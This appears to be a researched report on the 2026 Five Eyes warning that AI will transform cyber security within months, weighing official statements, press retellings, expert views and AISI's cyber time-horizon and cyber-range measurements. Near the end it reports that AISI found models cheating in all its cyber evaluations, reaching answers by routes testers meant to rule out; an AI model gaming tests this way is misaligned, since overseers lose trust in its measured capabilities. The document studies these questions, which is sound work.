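# Official claims that AI will change within "months, not years": how fast AI can shift and how far to trust the warnings

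## What the agencies said in June 2026, and what it could mean

In 2026 governments began telling businesses that artificial intelligence (AI) would change cyber security within months rather than years. The plainest warning came on 22 June from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six officials signed the three-page statement, "The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now": Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for the UK, and two Americans, David Imbordino of the National Security Agency and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

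Horne runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on defending its computer systems. A separate body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests what advanced AI models can do. In *Securing the age of AI*, an interview published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, GCHQ said that AISI is largely responsible for AI safety testing and that the NCSC works with it on tests that involve cyber security. New Zealand's agency is also called the NCSC, but "NCSC" alone means the British one here.

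The statement concerns "frontier" models. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, defines these as the most advanced models, so which models qualify changes with each major release. A forecast about frontier models is therefore about systems that may not exist yet, and it differs from a forecast about how soon everyone will have today's best model.

The agencies urged boards and executives to treat cyber risk as a core business risk, to give their security chiefs authority and resources, and to take five practical steps: limit which systems outsiders can reach, install security updates faster, deal with old, unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse for a breach. The agencies acknowledged that none of these steps is new. They also told defenders to use AI, because attackers already do. Raphael Satter, in Reuters'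 *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026), called the statement "light on details".

Since the advice is old, the case for urgency depends on the timeline. A company that installs updates faster loses little if the change takes three years. Replacing an ageing control system early is more expensive, so the date matters a good deal for that decision. Yet the agencies name no AI model, cite no test or intelligence source, do not say how much cyber capabilities would have to change to count as transformed, and give no probabilities.

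### The two "months" sentences

The agencies use "months" to make two different claims. The bolder one is a forecast. They wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", thereby "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". They then added the line that made the headlines: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

Much of this is open to interpretation. "Industry" could mean AI developers, security firms or the businesses that buy from them. "Capabilities" could belong to the models, or to the attackers and defenders who use them. The timeline could end when models beat expectations or when the transformation is complete. "Months" has no number attached, so three months and twenty would both fit.

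The agencies make the other claim near the end, where they write that because frontier AI is developing so quickly, "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". This is a much weaker claim than the forecast. Suppose a company assumes it has two weeks to install an update before anyone exploits the flaw, and a new model cuts that to two days. The assumption is now outdated, although attack and defence in general may have changed little. A reader can accept this claim and still reject the forecast, but it is hard to accept the forecast without this claim, since a transformation within months would make most assumptions about risk outdated. Evidence that assumptions become outdated quickly is therefore only weak support for the forecast.

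### Months until what?

AI can change at four stages, each at its own speed. *Ability* is what a model can do, *access* is who can get it, *use* is who uses it and for what, and *effect* is what happens in the world as a result. By mid-2026, there were examples of change within months at every stage.

The clearest official figure on ability came from two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders in April. They reported AISI's assessment that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Doubling every eight months multiplies a quantity by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. The ministers did not explain which quantity was doubling, so it is hard to say what the figure means for attacks.

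The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) cited AISI evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced models. Governments also wait for access to new models. The American company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in early April 2026, and AISI found it substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model it had tested before. Canada's signatory agency received Mythos in June as part of a staggered rollout, according to BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*, and the US government then forced Anthropic to suspend the model.

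The example for use is defensive. By 22 May, some six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic had counted 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities that Mythos had helped it find in open-source software. Bailey (2026) passed this figure on to Parliament in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use, and a candidate may still turn out to be a false alarm. According to UK Finance, Anthropic had disclosed only 1,596 of the candidates, or about 7%.

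As an example of an effect, UK Finance pointed to the May 2026 update from the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and 75 security issues, compared with a usual monthly total of fewer than five. This means more work for the customers who have to install the fixes, but it doesn't show whether more attacks succeeded.

In a July letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote that frontier models could plan and carry out cyber exploits on their own in testing environments. He said that only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions, and that they seemed to be using them mainly to find and repair flaws. Success in simulations did not by itself show that the models could reliably attack well-defended targets. Bailey added that none of these limits was sure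 to last. His letter separates what the models can do in tests from who can use them, how they are being used, and whether they could defeat strong defences. The June statement does not make these distinctions, and its readers interpreted it in different ways.

### How the claim changed in retelling

The agencies' own companion texts are milder than the joint statement. *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, the summary on the Australian Signals Directorate's website, leaves out the forecast and keeps only the sentence about assumptions going out of date. The reason given for this also changes, from the rapid development of frontier AI to AI shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

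*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, contains neither "months" sentence. Robinson instead told organisations to prepare now for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) followed on 24 June with its own statement, which also omits the forecast. All three agencies left the forecast out of what they wrote for their own publics, but they published or linked to the full joint text, so none of them was disowning it.

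The agencies' statement does not contain the phrase "months away" or any prediction about public release, but both appeared in press coverage. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported a warning that AI models "capable of wreaking havoc in the cyber domain" were "months away" from public availability, and that the agencies expected such hacking capabilities to be broadly available within the year. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* also presented the timing as a quotation. The forecast is reasonable enough, because open-source models have trailed the leading companies by about six to eight months, according to CyberScoop. But it concerns the spread of an existing ability, whereas the agencies wrote about models that would exceed expectations.

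Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* treats "months" as the time until attackers use powerful models, which it says "could be used to conduct cyber attacks in a matter of months". That fits badly with the agencies' own remark that adversaries are already using AI. The same article quotes Horne, who called for a "step change" in collective defence but gave no date.

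In the most alarming version, the Guardian told its readers that models capable of taking down governments and businesses were only months away, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* likewise described models that could overwhelm government and business defences. The agencies say nothing in the joint text about governments falling. The closest they come is a warning that an uncontained breach can grow into a major operational and financial crisis, and they give no date for it.

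*Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, made a smaller change. It summarised the agencies as warning that advanced models were "likely" to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The agencies had not used that word, which stands for a specific range of probability in British intelligence writing.

### Months measured against what organisations can do

Whether "months" is fast depends on how quickly the people who receive the warning can respond. An organisation's operational timescale is the weeks to months it needs to change its staffing, software updates, plans or rules. British finance in 2026 is an example. Mythos appeared in April. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on practical steps for firms in May, and an industry group that the Bank co-chairs published guidance in June. On 9 July, about three months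 after Mythos appeared, Bailey still described the regulators' consultation on cyber risk management as upcoming. If capabilities really double every four months, they would have grown by about two-thirds in that time.

A change spread over five years would leave room for many such rounds of adjustment, while a change within six months would leave room for one or two, so the missing number matters. A firm that sets its budget once a year can respond to a three-month deadline only by moving people and money it already has, while twenty months would give it at least one full budget round.

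The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that AI cuts the time defenders have to respond, in some cases from days or weeks to hours. Those hours are the time available to deal with a single flaw or attack. They are easy to confuse with the "months" in the joint statement, which refer to how soon the general conditions of attack and defence will change.

### Call to action and formal assessment

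The signatories called their statement a "call to action", which has a policy purpose because it is meant to get its readers to do something. Intelligence agencies also publish formal assessments, which analysts write to professional standards. In the UK, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets these standards. *Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA, 2025) requires a judgement to be falsifiable and to contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. Analysts must keep a fully referenced version for audit, separate what they know from what they assume, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They must also resist shaping the analysis to suit a policy.

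The words for probability come from a fixed scale, the probability yardstick, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out in seven ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
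| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The scale also stops analysts from using expressions that hint at a judgement without making one, such as PHIA's example, "if X were to occur then Y might happen". The June statement uses "are anticipated to" and "can become", which are not on the scale.

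Alongside the probability, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating reflects how good the information is, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. An event can be judged highly likely with low confidence because the evidence is thin or the situation is changing quickly. Rapid change will often be a reason for low confidence in forecasts about AI.

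NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, is an example of an assessment that follows the standards. The analysts give the period in the title, list the kinds of source they combined, from classified intelligence to academic work, and use the yardstick throughout. For instance, they saw a "remote chance" (about 5% or less) of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, a forecast that can be checked when that year comes.

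The British standards do not apply to a joint statement by five countries, and the lack of a probability does not prove that the evidence behind it was poor. Canada's agency had received Mythos that same month, and New Zealand's NCSC said that it was accessing frontier models, so the signatories may have known much more than they wrote. But a call for action can be specific. When Kendall and Jarvis made one in April, they named the model that worried them, credited AISI with the tests, and told businesses to plan for rapid gains "over the next year".

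## Three views of the "months" claim

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the cybercrime scholar Jonathan Lusthaus (2026), in *Mythical Threats*, saw the usual split between "hype merchants", who expected AI to bring revolutions, and sceptics, who called the news a "nothingburger". Most of the positions that officials and researchers have published are more careful than either. Some people think the agencies were right to say "months", or were late in saying it. Others agree that models improve within months but expect the consequences to take years, because organisations change slowly. A third group finds the claim too vague to check and points out that some of the people sounding the alarm gain from it.

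### The warning is right, or even late

The main argument for the warning is that defenders need time to prepare. In the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's copy of the joint text, the signatories write, "We must act before and be prepared to adapt". Anthropic, the company behind Mythos, makes the same case in *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. It expects abilities like those of Mythos to be widely accessible "within months", which would make attacks cheaper and faster, and it says the window for building an advantage is open now.

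Suppose a hospital needs eighteen months to replace an old records system, and attackers will have the abilities of today's best AI in eight. The hospital should have started ten months ago. Waiting for a successful attack on another hospital as proof of the threat would delay it further.

This reasoning works even when the forecast is doubtful. If the chance of a sharp rise in attacks is one in four, a precaution is worth its cost on average if it would prevent a loss more than four times as large. Installing updates faster probably meets that condition, while removing an industrial control system may not. But since preparing can make sense even at one in four, a good case for it is not evidence that the transformation is months away, though people can easily confuse the two.

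The remaining lead time depends on how soon other developers match the restricted models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, officials said the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency of the June statement. Two examples were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Fugu Ultra, from Sakana AI in Tokyo. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. Fugu Ultra switches between publicly available models, and Sakana says this brings it to the level of Mythos. If so, withholding one company's best model achieves less than it seems to.

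Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from matching American frontier models. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, thought it quite possible that China was already keeping very good models private. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney said in the centre's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away* that other states or companies could be developing models just as advanced as Mythos. Garbarino was talking about AI in general, and Stamos and Shen about what might exist, so none of them was measuring hacking ability.

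The idea that the warning came late has better support. In June the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after a threat intelligence report from Amazon alarmed it. CyberScoop noted that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what the report described. Rival states may also be working on harder problems than those in the public tests. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* describes leaked Chinese technical documents that outline efforts to build AI that can move through defended networks undetected.

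Richard Horne, the British signatory, had been pressing for urgency since April. In *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, Manthorpe (2026) reported for Sky News that Horne called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and asked organisations to act with "10 times urgency". Horne mainly expects AI to make attacks easier. In Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, he argues that AI reduces the time, skill and resources needed to find weaknesses, so poorly protected organisations will increasingly be exposed.

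Horne also conceded to Sky in April that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". In a statement two months later, he and the other signatories said they expected models to transform attack and defence fundamentally. The two views are consistent if a big enough rise in exposed flaws counts as a transformation, or if he expected much stronger models soon. The signatories did not explain which they meant.

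Steve Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, took the argument further than the agencies did. Blank, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, reasoned that if AI attacks keep growing exponentially, a company can't respond just once, because its spending on defence has to grow at the same rate as the threat. For example, if the threat doubles every four months and a project makes a company four times harder to attack, the threat catches up after eight months. This calculation assumes that threat and defence can be measured on one scale, which is doubtful because some measures, such as disconnecting a system from the internet, block whole classes of attack however good the attacker becomes.

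Blank thinks that attackers' advantage is temporary, and he hopes that AI-driven defence will produce a new balance. But he doubts that the largest firms' protection will reach others, and he expects the "long tail" of other systems to stay unpatched for years. Shen told CNN, in remarks that Scripps News carried, that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". So the people who find the warning justified agree that institutions are slow, and they count that slowness as part of the danger.

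### Models change in months, institutions in years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known advocates of the view that AI will change the world slowly. They argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but took a long time to have their full effect.

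They separate four steps. *Invention* is developing new AI methods, *innovation* is making products from them, *adoption* is a person or firm deciding to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads. Tests of models measure progress in invention, but economic effects come only with diffusion, which they say happens "over decades, not years".

Their main historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which required different ways of organising, hiring and training workers. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is now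 old, but it shows that many people can use a product without using it much.

Safety concerns slow change further. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how fast each round of road testing could expand.

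Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. This makes it hard to refute with evidence about AI's abilities, such as a shorter doubling time. Only quick changes in AI's use or effects would count against it.

They left military AI out of their analysis, but The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, made a similar case about armed forces in 2026. It put the American lead over open-source Chinese models at roughly three to six months and called that lead "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, said the delay lies in "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". Before commanders can rely on a system, it needs clean data, secure places to run, clear legal authority, someone accountable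 for it, and connections to old equipment that wasn't designed to work with it. OpenAI's models for the Pentagon, for instance, are available only through the cloud, so they can't go into weapons or field equipment.

The same article contains evidence on the other side. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec said that the US military already uses AI for intelligence and planning, and that Ukraine has built it into drone operations. Estes himself warned that a three-month gap between models "can disappear quickly" if one side is better at deploying them. A military that has solved its data and authority problems could adopt the next model much faster than the first.

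Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slow diffusion when they discuss cyber security. In May 2026 they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also accepted that adversaries can match frontier abilities within months, and that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. These are the main premises of the case for urgency. Using "AI as Normal Technology" to dismiss the June statement therefore misapplies an argument about jobs and productivity.

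They are calmer than the agencies because of the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a program that feeds many odd inputs to software to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and deeper access to the systems under test, so fuzzing became a core part of defence without any government having to restrict it.

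The precedent is encouraging, but language models may differ from fuzzers in an important way. According to ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Mythos found decades-old flaws in widely used code that millions of automated tests had missed. Defenders coped with the older tools, but we can't infer from this whether they can cope with the flaws those tools missed. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the security researcher known as lcamtuf declined to treat AI as "the same as fuzzing" and saw "a very fundamental shift" in the tools, but had mixed thoughts about its impact.

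TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* tells a longer version of the same history and argues that the security profession has forgotten how bad things once were. Computers used to ship with exposed services switched on, and criminals could rent ready-made kits for attacking web browsers for "pocket change". Software makers eventually changed the defaults, after a good deal of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that things were bad, writing that in the early years of internet worms the balance was briefly "completely upset" and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

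Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mostly with people who want governments to restrict AI models. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with the pair that AI's economic effects have so far been normal, but he thinks its risks justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent task is resilience. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and schools, and rewards for experts who report flaws. This is close to what the agencies recommend. But it also depends on governments passing laws, finding money and coordinating many separate bodies, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the US government has been bad at. If that work is late, slow institutions become a reason to expect more harm from a sudden gain in AI's abilities.

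### The claim is too vague to judge

The day after the agencies published their statement, John Battersby, a security specialist at Massey University in New Zealand, said he was a bit puzzled by it. In Newstalk ZB's *We need to go further* (2026), he called the warning alarming but undefined, and said it did not tell people much about what to do beyond what they were already doing, though he was concerned about AI himself.

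CyberScoop's reporters also noticed that the agencies' reasoning matched what experts had been saying publicly for months. If the agencies were passing on that consensus, the five governments' endorsement is not additional evidence for a reader who has already heard the experts. Outsiders cannot assess any secret evidence the agencies may also have had.

British officials have been more specific on the same subject. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* earlier quoted Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying there was a "realistic possibility" that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years. On the British probability yardstick, that phrase means slightly less than even odds. His forecast takes no more words than the sentence about months, and readers can disagree with it or check it later.

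Much of the criticism came earlier and concerned the alarm over Mythos. According to The Record, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said early claims risked overstating the immediate threat, since similar warnings had accompanied previous generations of AI tools. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who used to run the NCSC, spoke of a "frenzy". He welcomed AISI's evaluation because its testers had been open about its limits. The simulated networks had no security team watching them. Martin compared Mythos to a football striker who is brilliant against teams without a goalkeeper but hasn't yet faced a great goalkeeper.

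The critics also question the motives behind the warnings. Lusthaus said that some of the hype comes from AI companies and their advocates, and that releasing Mythos to only a few organisations added to its mystique. Anthropic promotes security products on the same page where it warns that the window is open now. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who discussed Mythos on ChinaTalk's podcast, advises Anthropic, as the podcast disclosed. Cyber security agencies have nothing to sell, but they can expect more blame for missing a threat than for issuing an unnecessary warning.

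A warning from someone with a motive to warn is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Anthropic benefits if people believe Mythos is dangerous, but AISI, which has no product to sell, also found it more capable at attack than any earlier model it had tested. There is also less evidence of such a motive for the agencies than for the companies. Battersby objected to the wording, and Schneier and Martin spoke two months before the June statement appeared.

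These critics accepted much of the argument from lead time, though they distrusted the excitement around one model. Martin said that AISI's tests showed hacking abilities "speeding up even more rapidly than previously thought", and he urged organisations to improve their defences during the "transfer window" that Anthropic's restrictions had given them. Schneier thought that the steady spread of hacking abilities should prompt organisations to reassess their defences. A vague forecast may still be right, and objecting only to its wording does not give a company another date to use when it decides what to spend this year.

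### Where the views part

Almost everyone quoted here would tell a company to install updates sooner. They disagree about five questions, and the answers matter most for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

One question is how fast AI's abilities are improving. The doubling times officials cite come from tests without active defenders, which Martin compares to a goal with no goalkeeper. A model that does twice as well in such a test may not be twice as dangerous to a defended network. If gains in tests do carry over to defended systems, the case for "months" becomes much stronger.

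The speed of AI progress could also change. AI might accelerate its own development by doing the research. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* offers early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Governments can also slow things down, at least by limiting access. After the export controls in June, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

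Views also differ on how AI will affect organisations. Horne expects it to expose those that neglect the basics, Blank expects small ones to stay exposed for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can keep up if somebody pays for it. All of them could be right about different organisations, since a large bank and a village school might face the same model in the same month with very different results.

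People also disagree about whether official forecasters have earned trust. Axios reported that Chinese and Japanese developers had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. If the agencies underestimated the pace last time, a reader might take their new warning more seriously, or might conclude that they are not very good at predicting when changes will happen.

Finally, it is unclear how much outsiders can verify. New Zealand's NCSC has its own access to frontier models and works with companies that have tested them, while most of the businesses it advises have neither. Even the agencies may know little about the models that matter most to them. Perez told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have limited visibility into the models China keeps private, so the real gap with America could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

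## How fast measured ability is moving

British ministers wrote in April 2026 that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. They were probably referring to the *cyber time horizon*, AISI's measure of the length of hacking task a model can complete by itself. At about that time, AISI's own estimates of the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months to a little under five.

### How AISI calculates a time horizon

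AISI's narrow cyber suite is a collection of small, self-contained hacking exercises. In each one, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. The method comes from AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI first works out how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then records how often each model succeeds at the tasks. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, so AISI can estimate a model's 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

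For example, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, which means the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks are similar to the ones in the suite. The 16 minutes are the expert's working time, and the model might need more or less. *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (Ballerano, 2026) also makes this distinction for other time horizons.

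AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Models usually do better when they can use more tokens, so a fixed limit makes it easier to compare old models with new ones.

Finally, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The formula is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model and says that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

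### From eight months to 4.7

The eight-month figure first appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The best models' horizon at a 50% success rate had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could already have been shorter.

In February 2026 AISI estimated a new doubling time of 4.7 months, which it published in May. At that rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year. The new estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The December chart went back to 2023, so some of the difference between the two estimates may come from leaving out the slower early years. The shorter doubling time therefore doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November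 and February.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend much on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The ministers' "four months" is close to the bottom of that range.

Two models released in April 2026 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

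The formula shows how large a jump this was. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about seven months before Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of eight months gives

16 × 2^(7/8) ≈ 29 minutes

and a doubling time of 4.7 months gives

16 × 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 45 minutes.

Mythos Preview was reliably completing tasks more than ten times as long as that.

This comparison exaggerates how fast the frontier moved, because Sonnet 4.5 was not on it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls it a "sub-cyber-frontier model". The best model of September 2025 would have had a longer horizon. But even if that horizon was already a full hour, seven months of growth at the faster rate would have brought it to only 2.8 hours, well short of eight. So the jump was real, although AISI wrote in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models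 were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

### How the token limit changes the answer

AISI's next estimate came in the middle of 2026. *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of the token limit by running the same tasks with different limits. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

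The token limit matters because long tasks use far more tokens than short ones. AISI roughly estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed limit therefore affects the longest tasks first, and a model may run out of tokens and fail even though it had the skill to continue. About 8% of the tasks in the suite were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more.

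Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period, but it shows that any measured doubling time depends partly on the token budget the tester chooses.

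The 2-hour figure seems inconsistent with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more, under the same limit. One possible reason is that a horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so failures on shorter tasks lower it even when a model completes the long ones. The figure might also describe the trend line rather than the best single model. Either way, it would be a mistake to calculate a growth rate from one horizon in the May post and another in the later post.

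### Tests that the best models have outgrown

AISI's tasks are too short to show at what length Mythos Preview would begin to fail. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and the model completed all six.

The 14-hour estimate has the same weakness. If AISI had not added longer tasks since May, 14 hours was longer than any task in the suite, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Without a token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

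The human times are also least certain for the six longest tasks, because AISI had only a few timings for them. If experts would need six hours for a task that AISI counts as taking ten, the best models' estimated horizons are too long. Errors in the human times could just as easily make those horizons too short.

In July, AISI reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers meant to rule out gets credit for a skill it may not have. Cheating can therefore make models look more capable than they are, while the token limit and AISI's simple software for running the models have the opposite effect. AISI considers its results an underestimate overall, and the large gains from higher token limits support that view.

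### Getting from a rate to a date

AISI concluded in May that the length of cyber tasks models could complete "has doubled on the order of months, not years". The Five Eyes agencies used nearly the same words in their June statement, but they were describing how soon AI would transform attack and defence, while AISI was describing how long one doubling takes. AISI added that its evidence did not show when models would reach any particular threshold.

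To turn a doubling time into a date, we need to know which horizon would count as a transformation. Call it H*. The waiting time is then

t = d × log2(H*/H0)

Suppose the important threshold is a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. Starting from 2 hours, the horizon must double 4.3 times, which takes about 20 months at 4.7 months per doubling. Starting from 14 hours, with the 2.9-month doubling time from the illustration above, reaching 40 hours takes less than five months. Both calculations use AISI's results for the same generation of models, and they differ mainly because of the token budget.

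Nobody has shown that any particular number of hours separates ordinary hacking tools from a transformation. If the right threshold were 400 hours, the first wait would be three years, but the better-funded models would already have passed a threshold of 10 hours. A short doubling time therefore makes the agencies' forecast more plausible but cannot confirm it.

### Simulated networks

A real intrusion takes many steps in sequence, and an attacker who is good at each one separately may still lose track partway through. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work its way through.

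By May 2026 AISI had two of these tests. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In both, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending the network.

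| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | not solved |

The results for the earlier version come from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower. AISI noted that this improvement came without a new model release, so tracking only launch dates will miss some progress.

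Measured ability also depends on the token budget. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, twelve times the limit AISI uses for its time horizons.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated security software on its machines. Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. The NCSC helped review the design.

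AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

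In about two months, OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-5.6 Sol was already strong, with the best results on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

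The time and cost of a run also fell quickly. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

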